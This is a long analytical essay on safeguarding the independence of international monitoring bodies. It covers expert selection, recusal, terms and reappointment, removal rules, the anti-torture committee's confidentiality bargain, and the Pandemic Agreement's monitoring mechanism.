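These numbers matter for Carraro's explanation. On an 18-member committee, 44 percent is about eight people. If they come from countries with different allies, each may want to protect a different state, and the need for consensus can block each one's favours. But officials from rival countries may also share an interest in keeping criticism of all governments mild. Where officials hold four-fifths of the seats, consensus could block the independent minority's recommendations. It also gives a partisan member bargaining power, since colleagues may accept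 softer wording to get an agreement.

There is some evidence that bias can survive the process. *How independent are independent human rights experts?*, published by the Swiss foreign policy think tank foraus, cites a study in which US allies tended to receive more positive reviews from the Committee against Torture. If better conduct does not explain the difference, consensus did not remove this bias. foraus still agrees with Carraro that the experts keep some independence from the states that elect them, and reports that many people consider them more accurate than bodies made up of governments.

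A job title is only a rough guide to independence. South Korea's nominee for the racial discrimination committee in 2025, Chinsung Chung, was an emeritus professor who also sat on an advisory committee of the foreign ministry. An academic post can also expose an expert to pressure. Cilevičs describes a member of a Council of Europe committee on minority languages who attended a meeting in 2012 without permission and then lost a senior university position. Cilevičs saw this as a state failing to honour its commitments rather than an attack on the expert's independence, but it would still have worried other academics who needed permission to travel.

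Governments also elect candidates for reasons unrelated to their qualifications. In a vote trade, one state supports another's candidate in return for support for its own, perhaps for a seat on a different UN body. Ploton and Brooks describe this as general practice, though the deals are secret, so their terms are hard to establish. A state that has already promised its vote has little reason to consider the other candidates' qualifications.

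Some elections offer little or no choice. In a "clean slate", there are as many candidates as seats, so everyone wins. For the racial discrimination committee's election in June 2025, states had nominated ten people for nine seats by the deadline, according to the United Nations' *Election of nine members of the Committee* (2025). Six of the ten were sitting members.

The Committee against Torture had a more open contest that October, with ten candidates for five seats as of late August, according to *Presentation of the candidates to the Committee Against Torture (CAT)* (2025) by the World Organisation Against Torture (OMCT). The women's rights committee filled 12 seats in June 2026, and IWRAW Asia Pacific's *Results of the CEDAW Elections 2026* (2026) lists eight of the winners as sitting members.

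The Human Rights Committee's election on 15 June 2026 again had 16 candidates for nine seats, but they were unevenly spread across regions. GQUAL's *Promoting Transparency, Independence, Gender and Geographical Balance* (2026) reports six candidates from Africa and five from Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one each from the Asia-Pacific and Western groups. Azerbaijan's nominee, Fuad Zarbiyev, came first with 131 votes, according to the news agency Trend. Zarbiyev is a law professor in Geneva, so a government's nominee may have an employer that the government does not control.

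### Which safeguards work?

The easiest safeguard is to publish criteria for membership. Before the 2025 torture committee election, OMCT and other NGOs sent governments a list of qualities to look for. NGOs also question candidates in public, but only nine of the 16 candidates for the Human Rights Committee took part in 2026. Governments and candidates can ignore both without penalty.

National selection procedures have the same weakness. In 2014, the UN General Assembly encouraged governments to adopt policies or processes for choosing nominees. The United Nations' *Mapping the practices of treaty bodies on the guidelines* (2020) reported that open and competitive selection was still the exception and that the UN had no transparent way to evaluate nominees' merits. One exception is the United Kingdom, which advertises these posts in major newspapers, according to Carraro.

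Screening works better when screeners can turn candidates away. Between 2002 and early 2013, the Council of Europe sub-committee made 120 recommendations on candidates for the anti-torture committee, and the ministers followed 100 of them. It also proposed rejecting 16 national lists, and the Assembly's senior bodies agreed every time. In another case, a postponement led a country to submit a better list. Cilevičs, a member of the Assembly, was arguing for it to have more power over appointments, and the figures do not measure whether the new members were more independent than those of other bodies. But they show that a political institution can regularly refuse weak lists without the system breaking down.

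A ban on serving officials would be the most direct answer to the Geneva Academy's figures. The chairs of the treaty bodies have asked governments since at least 1997 to stop nominating people whose jobs conflict with independence, and were still asking 20 years later. Cilevičs proposed that experts leave any conflicting post before they take their seats. The Assembly's narrower standard for the anti-torture committee excludes people who set national policy in the field, but not all civil servants. A complete ban could leave small countries with few qualified candidates, since most people there who know how prisons work may be state employees.

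Limits on how many members can share a nationality prevent one country from filling a body, but they don't affect members' loyalties. The anti-torture committee has one member per state, and the EU climate board takes no more than two people from any member state.

Progress on gender is easier to measure. The UN's disability committee had one woman among its 18 members in 2017–2018 and will have nine in 2027–2028, according to the International Disability Alliance's *CRPD Elections at COSP19*, which attributes the change partly to years of campaigning. The Human Rights Committee had six women out of 18 before its 2026 election, down from a peak of eight in 2017. GQUAL blames the nominations, because voters can choose only from the nominees. The voting also seems to have mattered in 2024, when women made up five of the 16 candidates and two of the nine winners. Both candidates who reached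 the required majority but didn't win a seat were women.

Regional quotas guarantee a spread of countries, while a free vote may leave a region out. The disability committee, for example, will have no member from the Western group in 2027–2028. But fixed regional seats also let each group settle the result in advance by putting forward only as many candidates as it has seats. The Human Rights Council, which approves special rapporteurs, has such seats, and in October 2026 its regional groups put forward exactly 15 countries for 15 places, according to ISHR's *#HRCelections2026* (2026). A quota is therefore safer when each region has to offer more candidates than it has seats.

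### The case for letting states choose

Morris records that in UN consultations in 2020, some governments defended their control over nominations by pointing out that the treaties give it to them. A practical argument is that treaty bodies need governments to act on findings they cannot enforce, and a government may listen more to people it helped to choose. A former official may also know which ministry could carry out a recommendation and what it would object to. Cilevičs similarly argues that a larger role for the parliamentary Assembly would give the selection more democratic legitimacy, and so give the monitoring bodies more authority.

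There is little evidence that governments listen more to committees whose members they helped choose. According to Ploton and Brooks, China has regularly tried to get members favourable to it elected, yet still responded vehemently when the Committee against Torture reached conclusions it disliked. Political selection may do more to keep governments in the system than to make them comply with it. A government that had no part in choosing a committee could dismiss its findings as the opinions of outsiders.

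The anti-torture committee's procedure is a good compromise. Governments still make the final choice, so they cannot easily disown the members, but parliamentarians can send back a poor list. The treaty bodies could add a similar step without taking the vote away from states. foraus suggests involving civil society and national human rights institutions in the process, and having outside bodies, perhaps at public universities, monitor the experts' political independence.

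### Disclosing an interest and stepping aside

Even carefully selected experts have jobs, shares, relatives and a nationality, any of which may compromise their independence. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU, publishes its experts' declarations of interests item by item, so a journalist or a rival company can check them. WHO asks experts to declare their interests before they take part, and its staff evaluate the answers, as they did for the food study. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, a committee reviews declarations confidentially.

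The arrangements differ in who does the checking. Public declarations let the most people check, but some good candidates will not want their finances published online. Experts may tell a confidential committee more, though outsiders then have to trust its judgement. WHO can act before a discussion starts, but its staff may be reluctant to lose a specialist they have just recruited.

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, because the expert can still argue and vote. When a committee member announces "my brother works for this ministry", colleagues must guess how much to discount the member's opinion. Recusal avoids this guesswork by keeping the member out of the discussion and the decision.

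The treaty bodies rely on recusal because they judge the conduct of particular states. Under guidelines their chairs endorsed in 2012, members take no part in the review of their own country. They may watch the public meeting but must leave the private ones, where the committee agrees on its conclusions. The rules are stricter for individual complaints, where a member from the accused state may not be present at all or influence the case.

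The Committee on the Rights of the Child also keeps members off the team that questions a state if their own country is in conflict with that state or has no diplomatic relations with it. Several committees decide questions about a member's conflict of interest without that member in the room.

Recusal may not stop members from influencing reviews of their own countries. *Experts’ active representation in the UN treaty bodies* (2025) finds that the longer a member of the Committee against Torture had served, the less critical the committee's reports on that member's home country were. The study, which also draws on interviews, interprets this as members coming to represent their countries more actively. Since the committee's rules keep members out of reviews of their own states, any such influence probably works through colleagues, who may hesitate to criticise the country of someone they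 have worked with for years. But countries that keep a member in place for a long time may also differ from the rest in how they treat prisoners, which could also explain the pattern.

Some critics worry more about ties to campaigners than to governments. C-Fam, a conservative advocacy group, argues that many treaty body members have professional and personal links to well-funded organisations whose causes they then promote. It wants candidates' backgrounds investigated and members held to a code of conduct. The 2012 guidelines already treat affiliation with an organisation as a possible conflict, so the harder question is who would enforce such a code. China has also pushed for one, which Ploton and Brooks see as an attempt at control. Governments with the power to punish members under the code would be tempted to start with the harshest critics, but if the committees enforced it themselves,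 members would have to judge their friends.

Recusal can be impractical on a scientific panel. An expert who owns shares in one drug company can leave the room when that company's product comes up, but a climate scientist with money from an oil company would have to miss most of an assessment. When an interest covers the whole subject, the organisation has to decide before the appointment whether to accept the expert with a public declaration or choose someone else.

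## How long should members serve, and can they be reappointed or removed?

Even carefully selected members can come under pressure once they take office. Those who hope for a second term have a reason not to upset the people who grant it, and the rest will usually need another job afterward, which gives them a reason not to upset potential employers.

### What a harsh report costs its author

A small model shows how the incentive works:

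cost of a harsh report = (fall in the chance of reappointment × value of a second term) + (fall in the chance of a good next job × value of that job)

Suppose a second term is worth $300,000 more to a full-time inspector than the next best use of those years. The figure can include status and interest as well as pay. If a mild report leaves an 80 percent chance of reappointment and a harsh one leaves 60 percent, the harsh report lowers the inspector's expected gain by 0.2 × $300,000 = $60,000. If it also cuts the chance of a senior post at home, worth an extra $200,000, from 30 to 20 percent, the expected loss rises by $20,000 to $80,000.

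If the term is non-renewable, a member has no chance of reappointment whatever the report contains, so the $60,000 cost disappears but the $20,000 cost remains. A ban on later employment can remove the $20,000 cost too, but only for the employers it covers.

How far a member's chance of reappointment falls after offending a government depends on who decides. A UN treaty body member needs the home government to nominate them again. If it refuses because the member offended it, the chance drops from 80 percent to zero, which costs the member $240,000. A foreign government with one vote among 171 can reduce the chance much less on its own. Where reappointment needs consensus, any one government can block it, so offending a foreign government can cost the member as much as offending the home government.

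The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which heard appeals in trade disputes, worked by consensus. Its seven members served four-year terms and could be reappointed once. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea and publicly linked its decision to four cases that Chang had helped to decide. *Independence at the Top of the Triangle* (Hillman 2017) gives a first-hand account of an earlier dispute over reappointment. Hillman, the American member, came up for reappointment in 2011. According to the trade press, US officials thought that Hillman had not dissented aggressively enough in cases about anti-import measures. Yet the Appellate Body had ruled for the United States in the only one of Hillman's cases that directly challenged such a US measure.

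### Judges who lost the chance of a second term

Cases like these show that governments do punish judges, but not whether judges change their decisions to avoid punishment. The best evidence on that question comes from the European Court of Human Rights. Each member state has one judge there, who sits on cases against that state. Until 2010, judges served six years and could seek another term. A reform then replaced this system with a single nine-year term, which applied immediately to judges already in office.

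Stiansen, in *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*, found that the court's judges became significantly less likely to side with the state that had nominated them once they knew they could not be reappointed. Because the study follows judges who were already in office, the change can't be explained simply by governments nominating more independent people. Larsson, Squatrito and colleagues (2022), in *Selection and Appointment in International Adjudication*, a review of 24 international courts, report the same finding from the published version of the study.

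The effect on the court's judgments was probably smaller than on individual votes, because the national judge has only one of seven votes in an ordinary chamber. Earlier research that Larsson and colleagues review found that judges favoured their own state when it was accused but did not vote in its interests in other cases.

The timing leaves some doubt about the cause. The 2010 reform also changed how the court handled weak and routine cases, which may have changed the mix of cases reaching the chambers. Some judges may also have stopped counting on a second term before 2010, because states had agreed on the reform in 2004 and Russia then held it up for years. If so, the study would understate the effect.

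Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, analysed the arguments in separate opinions, which the same court's judges may add to a judgment. After the change, judges wrote more of these opinions, and more of the opinions criticised the judge's own state while fewer defended it. Judges on single terms were also more likely to describe a violation as a systemic problem and to advise their state on how to fix it. Because separate opinions are optional, the findings apply mainly to judges who wanted to say something publicly. Still, the results fit Stiansen's, and advising a state on how to fix a systemic problem is closer to a monitor's work than voting is.

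Neither study shows that serving a single term makes people stop caring about their careers. Stiansen points out that governments can reward loyal judges with other prestigious posts, and Larsson and colleagues add that a judge often needs the home state's support to get such a post.

### How far the evidence carries over to part-time experts

Most experts on monitoring bodies have less to lose than a judge if they are not reappointed. Treaty body members and special rapporteurs draw no salary from the UN, so a second term brings them mainly status and influence. If a part-time expert values that term at $20,000, the same 20-point fall in the chance of reappointment costs $4,000. But many return after every session to a main job that their government controls or can influence. For them, most of the pressure comes from the government's power over that job, which a single-term limit does not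 change.

Treaty body members also take no part in reviews of their own countries, which partly limits the route of influence that Stiansen measured. Even so, the Committee against Torture was gentler on the home countries of long-serving members, and its treaty sets no limit on re-election. Special rapporteurs are more exposed than committee members because they sign their own reports. Comparing their first terms with their second, after which they must leave, would be a more direct test than any study of judges.

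On balance, the court studies are good evidence that reappointment affects what people do in office, but weak evidence about how much a single term would change an unpaid expert's behaviour.

### The judicial trilemma

The legal scholar Jeffrey Dunoff and the political scientist Mark Pollack argue that an international court can maximise only two of the three values of independence, accountability and transparency. They count a court as accountable if its judges must seek reappointment, and as transparent if outsiders can see how each judge voted. If a court is both, governments can punish a judge for particular votes by refusing a second term, which puts the judge's independence at risk.

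The European Court of Human Rights gives up accountability because its judges, who sign their opinions, cannot be reappointed. The EU's Court of Justice has renewable six-year terms but gives up transparency by publishing neither votes nor dissents. Members of the WTO Appellate Body could dissent anonymously, but only three heard each case, so governments could often guess who had dissented.

Hillman accepts that independence should come first but objects that the trilemma is too simple, because it gives each court a single score for accountability regardless of whom the judges answer to. In Hillman's view, a judge who answers to many states roughly equally has less to fear than one who answers only to the home state. This is convincing where a majority decides, but much less so where each state has a veto, as at Hillman's own court, because every additional state can then end a judge's career.

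Evidence from the EU court challenges the theory in a different way. In *Shaping the Bench*, Hermansen and Naurin (2023) studied all 248 occasions between 1952 and 2020 when a judge on the court could have been reappointed. Judges were significantly less likely to be reappointed if their home government had since been replaced by one with different politics. Secret voting had not protected these judges' seats. A later version of the paper adds that reappointment rates remained high, and disputes the belief that renewable terms weaken independence.

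That conclusion goes too far. Secret voting may still leave judges free to rule against their governments, even if it doesn't protect their seats. A judge who will lose the post after an election at home, regardless of how they rule, gains nothing by ruling for the government. In the model, the chance of reappointment falls for reasons unrelated to what the judge did. The study does show that renewable terms let governments change a court's membership even when they can't influence its sitting judges.

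In *Independence and Impartiality in the Judicial Trilemma*, Keller and Meier largely agree with the theory but doubt that single terms are enough. Keller was a judge at the European Court of Human Rights when they wrote. They point out that the court's judges are immune from legal action only for their official work, so a government could prosecute a judge over something unrelated during a trip home. Some former judges have also come under pressure over their work at the court. They want stronger immunity, though not for offences that plainly have nothing to do with retaliation.

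A committee resembles the EU court if it agrees its text by consensus and does not publish who argued for what. Special rapporteurs are in a riskier position because they sign their reports and can hope for a second term.

### Rules in force

The founding texts differ most on whether members can return:

| Body | Term | Further terms | Who decides on another term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven of the ten UN treaty bodies, including the Human Rights Committee and the Committee against Torture | 4 years | No limit | The home government nominates and states vote |
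| The other three, on disability, enforced disappearances and the prevention of torture | 4 years | One | As above |
| Special procedures, thematic mandates | 3 years | One, for a maximum of six years | The Human Rights Council |
| UN Joint Inspection Unit | 5 years | One | The UN General Assembly |
| World Bank Inspection Panel | 5 years | None | Nobody |

The Joint Inspection Unit has up to 11 full-time inspectors, who check how well UN organisations are run and how they spend their money. Because inspectors draw a UN salary, a second term is worth much more to them than to an unpaid rapporteur. Governments reappoint them through the General Assembly but do not run the organisations day to day. An inspector who wants a second term therefore risks less by criticising a UN manager than by criticising something that powerful states want.

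The Human Rights Council has reduced the incentive for its thematic experts to please governments in order to be reappointed. Under a statement it adopted in 2008, they receive a second three-year term unless the Council's president passes on information that they have persistently broken the code of conduct. A government that wants to block an expert's reappointment because it dislikes a report has to accuse the expert of misconduct, which is harder than voting against reappointment. The rule does not protect experts if the Council ends the mandate itself. The Security Council's sanctions Ombudsperson has had even less job security, working on a series of short contracts.

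The World Bank's Inspection Panel has the strictest rules. Its 1993 founding resolution barred executive directors, their advisers and Bank Group staff from joining for two years after they left the Group. Panel members serve a single term, and the Group may never employ them afterward. The waiting period keeps people from judging projects they recently worked on, and the lifetime ban removes any incentive to favor the Bank in the hope of a later job there.

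The ban on later employment at the World Bank does not cover governments, consultancies or other development banks, so a member who hopes to work for one of them may still be cautious. The ban may also deter a 40-year-old resettlement specialist, who has few other employers as large as the Bank and may not want to give up the chance to work there for a five-year post. Such a rule favours people near the end of their careers, who may be more independent but less familiar with recent practice. It would be hard to apply to a committee of part-time experts, since many of them already work for a government or public university and have to return there.

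### The case for a second term

Members get better at the work with experience. Hillman writes that someone on a four-year term at the Appellate Body might want another simply because it takes so long to learn the case law and procedures and build good relations with colleagues. If learning takes a year, it uses up a third of a single three-year term but only a sixth of six years of service.

Larsson and colleagues list other possible drawbacks of single terms, though they know of no research that tests whether these occur. Permanent staff may gain influence over members as turnover increases, a court's decisions may become less consistent, and good candidates may refuse a post that cannot be renewed. All three are plausible for monitors. Losing good candidates is a particular concern in technical fields where only a few dozen people in the world have the necessary skills and no conflict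 of interest.

The prospect of renewal might also make members work harder. Hermansen and Naurin found that EU judges who had held many influential positions at the court were more likely to be reappointed, but only when the court assigned those positions selectively rather than by rota or chance. Governments were in effect relying on other judges' opinions of who was good. This arrangement rewards effort but gives the court's leaders, who control the positions, power over their colleagues.

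Accountability is a stronger argument for reappointment. A member who never reads the documents or shows obvious bias should not keep the post indefinitely. But reappointment is a poor remedy, because a government can use the same vote to remove the best member without admitting why. Hillman would give Appellate Body members longer single terms and let WTO members respond to rulings they dislike in other ways, including by adopting their own binding interpretations of the rules. States can similarly publish a reply to a monitor's report, or correct its facts, without having any say over its author's reappointment.

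A longer single term addresses the concern about learning. The European Court of Human Rights lengthened its terms from six years to nine when it ended reappointment. *The Composition of a Multilateral Investment Court and of an Appeal Mechanism* (Kaufmann-Kohler and Potestà, 2017) recommends long, non-renewable terms for a proposed court for disputes between investors and states. In 2006, however, the ECOWAS court in West Africa replaced renewable five-year terms with single terms of only four years. Larsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that the motive was to let more countries have a judge.

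The case for one long term is strong for full-time investigators, because they have the most to lose if they are refused reappointment. Unpaid experts may not want to commit to nine years. For them, one term of about six years, or three years with nearly automatic renewal for another three, keeps most of the experience and removes much of the threat of non-renewal.

### Staggered terms

When members can serve only one term, it matters whether their terms end together. Suppose a committee has 18 members who serve four-year terms, and new members arrive with no experience of the committee. Staggered terms would replace nine members every two years, whereas terms that end together would replace all 18 every four years and leave the committee with no experienced members.

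| | Nine seats every two years | All 18 seats every four years |
|---|---|---|
| Average experience just after an election | 1 year | 0 years |
| Average experience just before the next one | 3 years | 4 years |
| Average over the whole cycle | 2 years | 2 years |
| Seats that one election can change | 9 | 18 |

Staggered terms prevent a complete turnover, in which 18 new members would inherit a backlog and only the secretariat would know how the body works. Nine members have always served at least two years, although staggering does not raise the members' average experience.

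Staggered terms also limit what one election can do. If all terms end together, a group of governments that wins every seat in a single vote fills the whole committee for four years. If terms are staggered, it fills half and must win again two years later to fill the rest. Where decisions need consensus, those nine members can still hold up a text, as even one member can. But they can't rewrite the committee's approach without persuading someone from the other half.

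Staggered terms are most useful where members cannot be re-elected, because re-election also keeps experienced people on the body. If two-thirds of outgoing members return, as happened in the 2026 election to the women's rights committee, even a vote on all 18 seats at once would leave 12 experienced members.

A new body has to deliberately stagger its members' terms. The Human Rights Committee drew lots after its first election to decide which nine of its 18 members would serve only two years. The Inspection Panel's first three members received terms of three, four and five years. The terms of all 40 members of the UN AI Panel, by contrast, expire on the same date.

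### Empty seats

Fixed terms create a weakness if governments can refuse to fill vacancies. From 2017 the United States went further than it had with Chang and blocked every appointment to the Appellate Body. Staggered terms slowed the body's collapse, but by December 2019 it had one member left and needed three to hear a case. Larsson and colleagues give a second example, in which Zimbabwe blocked appointments and reappointments to a southern African regional tribunal, which then could not accept new complaints.

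Both bodies required consensus, which let a single state veto a decision. Majority voting removes that veto. Members can also stay in office until their successors arrive, as they do at the EU's Court of Justice, so that a government gains nothing by blocking a replacement. But members who stay on no longer have a fixed term, because governments can end their service at any time by agreeing on someone else.

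Gulati (2020), in *Judicial Independence at International Courts and Tribunals*, argues that it is better to let a court disappear for a while than to keep one that lacks basic independence. That makes sense for a trade court, whose biased judgments bind the losing party, but less sense for a monitor. A prison committee with a few compromised members can still visit cells and publish what it finds, and if it disappears, there might be no visits at all.

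Sudden vacancies need different rules because an election takes months. If a member of the Committee against Torture dies or resigns, the country that nominated them appoints another of its citizens for the rest of the term. The appointment stands unless at least half of the states that are party to the treaty object within six weeks. This fills the seat quickly but gives the nominating government an almost free choice of replacement. When a seat on the Human Rights Committee becomes vacant with more than six months left in the term, the states hold a new election, which is slower but lets other countries nominate candidates.

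### Who can remove a member?

Every monitoring body needs a way to remove a member who stops working or takes a bribe. Larsson and colleagues found that most international courts leave this decision to the judges. At the European Court of Human Rights, for instance, two-thirds of the judges must agree. Most court statutes allow removal for misconduct or inability to work. Six of the 24 courts they studied leave removal entirely to states. At the Economic Court of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, the state that appointed a judge decides alone, so a fixed term doesn't protect a judge whose government is dissatisfied.

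Removals are very rare. This may mean that misconduct is rare, or that members are too loyal to each other to act, a danger that Larsson and colleagues also mention. Removal is especially hard on the Human Rights Committee, which can declare a seat vacant only if all the other members agree that the person has stopped doing the job for a reason other than temporary absence. This rule does not cover a member who attends every meeting but follows instructions from a ministry, and a single loyal colleague can block any removal.

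The World Bank's executive directors can remove a member of the Inspection Panel, but only for cause. This guards against members protecting their friends on the Panel, but it gives the decision to the board of the institution the Panel investigates, and "for cause" is open to interpretation. A safer rule would list the grounds for removal, have a few outside judges establish the facts, and let the directors act only if those judges found the case proven.

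## What may the body examine, and what force does its advice have?

Members with secure terms still need a mandate that lets them find things out. The mandate is the text that says what a body may examine, by what means, for whom and for how long. Governments can use its wording to limit a body without putting pressure on any member. Five clauses matter most:

| Clause | Narrow version | Broad version |
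|---|---|---|
| What starts an inquiry | The state's own periodic report | Also a complaint or the body's own decision |
| What information the body can demand | Only what the state chooses to report | Anything it needs for the task |
| Visits | The state must agree to each one | The state agrees once, when it joins the treaty |
| Confidentiality | Covers the findings | Covers only sources and personal data |
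| Publication | The state decides | The body decides |

The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT), a Council of Europe body, has the broad version of the first three clauses and the narrow version of the last two. This combination was deliberate, and its results are mixed.

### What starts an inquiry

Most reviews begin with a report that the state writes about itself. The UN human rights committees review each state every two to five years, and the International Labour Organization's experts review reports every year (Lehtimaki, Reidy and colleagues, 2021, *Independent Review and Investigation Mechanisms to Prevent Future Pandemics*). A fixed timetable means that powerful states are reviewed like all others, without anyone having to accuse them first. Because the first account comes from the state itself, many committees also accept "shadow reports" from campaigners and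 UN agencies.

The International Monetary Fund sends its own staff to each member country, usually once a year, to write the report. Members must give the staff the information they need, although a government that refuses faces no legal consequences.

Complaints bring in cases that a review every four years would miss, provided victims know the procedure exists and dare to use it. A political body can also refer a case. The UN Security Council, the General Assembly, the Secretary-General and the Human Rights Council can send fact-finding missions, but governments that control a referral can withhold it to protect an ally.

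A body that can open its own inquiries can act without a complainant or a sponsor, but it still needs money. According to the CPT's *35th General Report* (2026), the committee made a record 22 country visits in 2025, including 14 ad hoc visits outside the regular cycle. Extra funds from member states, including a voluntary German contribution, paid for four of the 22 visits, which let the committee inspect more prisons under the same legal powers.

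### The torture committee's bargain

Most bodies that carry out on-site inspections need the host state's agreement each time. Lehtimaki and colleagues list three exceptions: the treaties on nuclear energy, chemical weapons and the prevention of torture. Under the Council of Europe's *European Convention for the Prevention of Torture* (2002), a state consents to inspections by joining and cannot attach reservations.

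The committee first notifies the government that it intends to visit. Its delegation may then enter any place where a public authority holds people, at any hour and without further warning. The government must let the delegation travel freely and provide a full list of places of detention, along with any other information it needs. When requesting information, the committee must take account of national law and professional ethics. Delegates can talk to detainees in private and to anyone else who may have relevant information.

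A government can object to a visit only in exceptional circumstances and on five grounds: national defence, public safety, serious disorder in the place of detention, a person's medical condition, or an urgent interrogation about a serious crime. Even a valid objection only delays the visit. The government and the committee must immediately discuss how the committee can do its work, for example by moving the detainee somewhere the delegation can see them. Until the visit takes place, the government must keep the committee informed about that person. A general exception for "national security", with no duty to find an alternative, would let a government keep the committee out of any place it chose.

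In return for this access, the committee keeps its report, the information behind it and its talks with the government confidential, and members must maintain that confidentiality after they leave. The committee decides what the report says after considering the government's observations, but the report is published only if the government agrees.

When a government refuses to cooperate or to improve conditions, the committee's one recourse is to make a public statement, which requires the agreement of two-thirds of its members. With 42 members in office at the end of 2025, this took 28 votes. The CPT's *Public statements* lists 11 made between 1992 and 2024: four on Russia, two each on Turkey and Bulgaria, and one each on Greece, Belgium and Azerbaijan.

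Most governments eventually publish the committee's reports. By the end of 2025 the committee had sent about 520 reports to the Council of Europe's 46 member states, and only 23 of those remained unpublished. Russia, which stayed in the convention after the Council expelled it in 2022, had received 27 reports and kept 23 of them secret.

Critics of the bargain can point to those 23 Russian reports. The committee visited Russia 30 times between 1998 and 2021, but despite four public statements, prisoners' families, the courts and other governments could read almost nothing of what it found. Defenders can reply that inspectors at least got into Russian prisons over those 23 years, where they could speak to detainees and raise problems with officials on the spot. Russia might never have signed a treaty that let the committee publish everything. It eventually left despite the confidentiality,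 and its withdrawal took effect on 1 November 2026, according to the CPT's *Russia officially withdraws from the Council of Europe’s Anti-Torture Convention* (2026).

Publication is also an imperfect sign of cooperation. Civic Solidarity's *Anti-torture Committee (CPT) issues public statement on Azerbaijan* attributes the committee's 2024 statement to an "outright refusal" to cooperate. Yet by the end of 2025, all but one of the 13 reports on Azerbaijan were public.

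Some governments have gone beyond the original bargain and agreed in advance to let all future reports be published. In 2025 San Marino became the eighteenth to do so, and the United Kingdom and Latvia followed early in 2026. Agreeing in advance is easy for a government that does not yet know what the inspectors will find. The arrangement is voluntary, so the states with the most to hide can decline. A time limit on secrecy, after which the committee could publish by an ordinary majority, would cover those states too, but only if they accepted it.

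### A complete draft mandate

*Independent Monitoring for the Pandemic Accord* (2023) is a rare example of a full mandate that outsiders drafted for governments to consider. Spark Street Advisors, an advisory group, and UNU-IIGH, the UN University's institute for global health, wrote it while WHO's members were negotiating a treaty on pandemics. They interviewed 54 experts and borrowed most clauses from existing bodies. According to a summary by Spark Street Advisors, the negotiating text of October 2023 allowed for an "Implementation and Compliance Committee" of experts nominated by states. The proposal was meant to show that such a committee could be independent.

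The committee would check whether each state's report to the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all states in the treaty, was on time, complete and accurate. It would not judge how well prepared the country was. If a government reported a working network of disease laboratories, for example, the committee could check that claim against WHO evaluations, academic studies and local news, and conclude that half the laboratories were closed. It could not say that the country needed twice as many unless the treaty required them. This narrow task would make it harder to accuse the committee of meddling in health policy.

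The body would have fifteen expert members, each serving in a personal capacity for one six-year term, and states would replace about half of them every three years. No model for a non-renewable term was found among the bodies the design drew on, although the World Bank's Inspection Panel has one. Each state could nominate one of its residents, and a subgroup of states would elect the members by secret ballot. Employees of government departments could not serve, members could not review their own countries, and their declarations of interest would be public.

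Besides the state's own report, the committee could use shadow reports, official documents, media coverage and confidential complaints. If it suspected that a report was false or incomplete, it could propose a visit, but it would need the state's consent, whereas the torture committee has a right of entry. A state could not block a finding by refusing a visit, because the committee would then reach its conclusions from other sources.

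The committee would report every year to the Conference, to heads of state and to the public. It could raise serious cases with the Conference and with the World Health Assembly, where all WHO members meet. Committee members would try to reach consensus, and any who disagreed could write a dissent. A state facing a complaint would have to answer it and later report on what it had done about the committee's recommendations.

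The draft's weakest point is its funding. It calls for money that is "up-front, unconditional, ring-fenced, and sustained", with at least two years committed in advance. But the Conference would approve the budget every year, so the states under review could cut it after a harsh report. Another weakness is that the secretariat would sit in the office of WHO's Director-General, even though a firewall is meant to separate the committee from any institution that negative reports might embarrass. WHO is exposed to that embarrassment because it has to work with the health ministries of the states under review every day.

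The rules on publication are also flawed, because they would give the worst conduct the least publicity. The annual report would be public, but an inquiry into "gross and reliably attested violations" would be confidential, and the committee could publish its report only with the state's consent. The rule on inquiries comes from the UN treaty bodies, where it has the same effect.

### What the Pandemic Agreement provides instead

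Governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 without this committee. The treaty text ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025) instead requires the Conference to set up a monitoring "mechanism" at its second meeting.

| | 2023 proposal | Adopted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | 15 independent experts | The text does not say |
| Task | Check that reports are timely, complete and accurate | "Consider" states' reports and help states carry out the treaty |
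| Other sources | Shadow reports, complaints, visits | The text mentions none |
| Result | Public annual report and referral of serious cases | Non-binding recommendations and periodic reports to the Conference |
| Who sets or changes the detailed rules | Two-thirds of states could change them | All states must agree on them |

The agreement requires the mechanism to be "non-adversarial, non-punitive and cognizant of respective national circumstances". This approach makes sense for a poor country that lacks laboratories, because it needs money more than criticism and the mechanism may recommend support for it. A government that expects help may also report its problems more honestly than one that expects blame. But the approach assumes that governments fail mainly because they lack resources, and it offers little against a government that hides an outbreak to protect its trade or tourism.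 Spark Street Advisors and UNU-IIGH also cite evidence that self-reports to treaty bodies are often late, missing or poor.

States could still choose independent experts when they write the rules, since nothing in the text forbids it. But the rules need consensus, so any one state can block this. The requirement to publish states' reports online, subject to national law on confidentiality and privacy, may be more useful. Universities and campaign groups could use the reports to do some of the checking, though without the standing of an official committee.

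None of this will happen soon. The treaty opens for signature only after WHO's members adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect, according to Connected to India's *WHO member states adopt historic Pandemic Agreement to strengthen global health security*. Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave negotiators another year to finish the annex. The first Conference must meet within a year of the treaty taking effect, and only the second can approve the mechanism. Even if negotiators meet their new deadline of May 2027, the decade could easily end before the mechanism exists.

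### How advice can bind without legal force

A recommendation can be hard to ignore even if it is not binding, and the simplest way to make it harder to ignore is to require the recipient to reply. The torture committee asks governments for a detailed response to each report, and most engage with it seriously. Several, however, answer findings of police violence by quoting the laws that prohibit it, which does not show that officers obeyed those laws. A duty to reply therefore works best if the body can comment on the reply and the public can read both.

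Follow-up reports make it harder for countries to ignore advice until it is forgotten. Members of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, must report regularly on their progress after a review, and the task force checks again after five years. The Universal Periodic Review of human rights also checks progress, but Lehtimaki and colleagues criticise it for lacking a formal follow-up procedure within each country. If there is no such procedure, a foreign ministry can accept a recommendation in Geneva and the interior ministry may never see it.

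Direct access to ministers helps with that problem, because a prison governor may agree that a cell is too small but cannot build another prison or change sentencing law. In 2025 the torture committee held six rounds of high-level talks with ministers and other senior decision-makers, mainly about recommendations it had made many times before. The need for such talks is evidence of the limits of advice. In some prisons the committee visited that year, people had less than two square metres each, when its minimum standard for shared cells is four.

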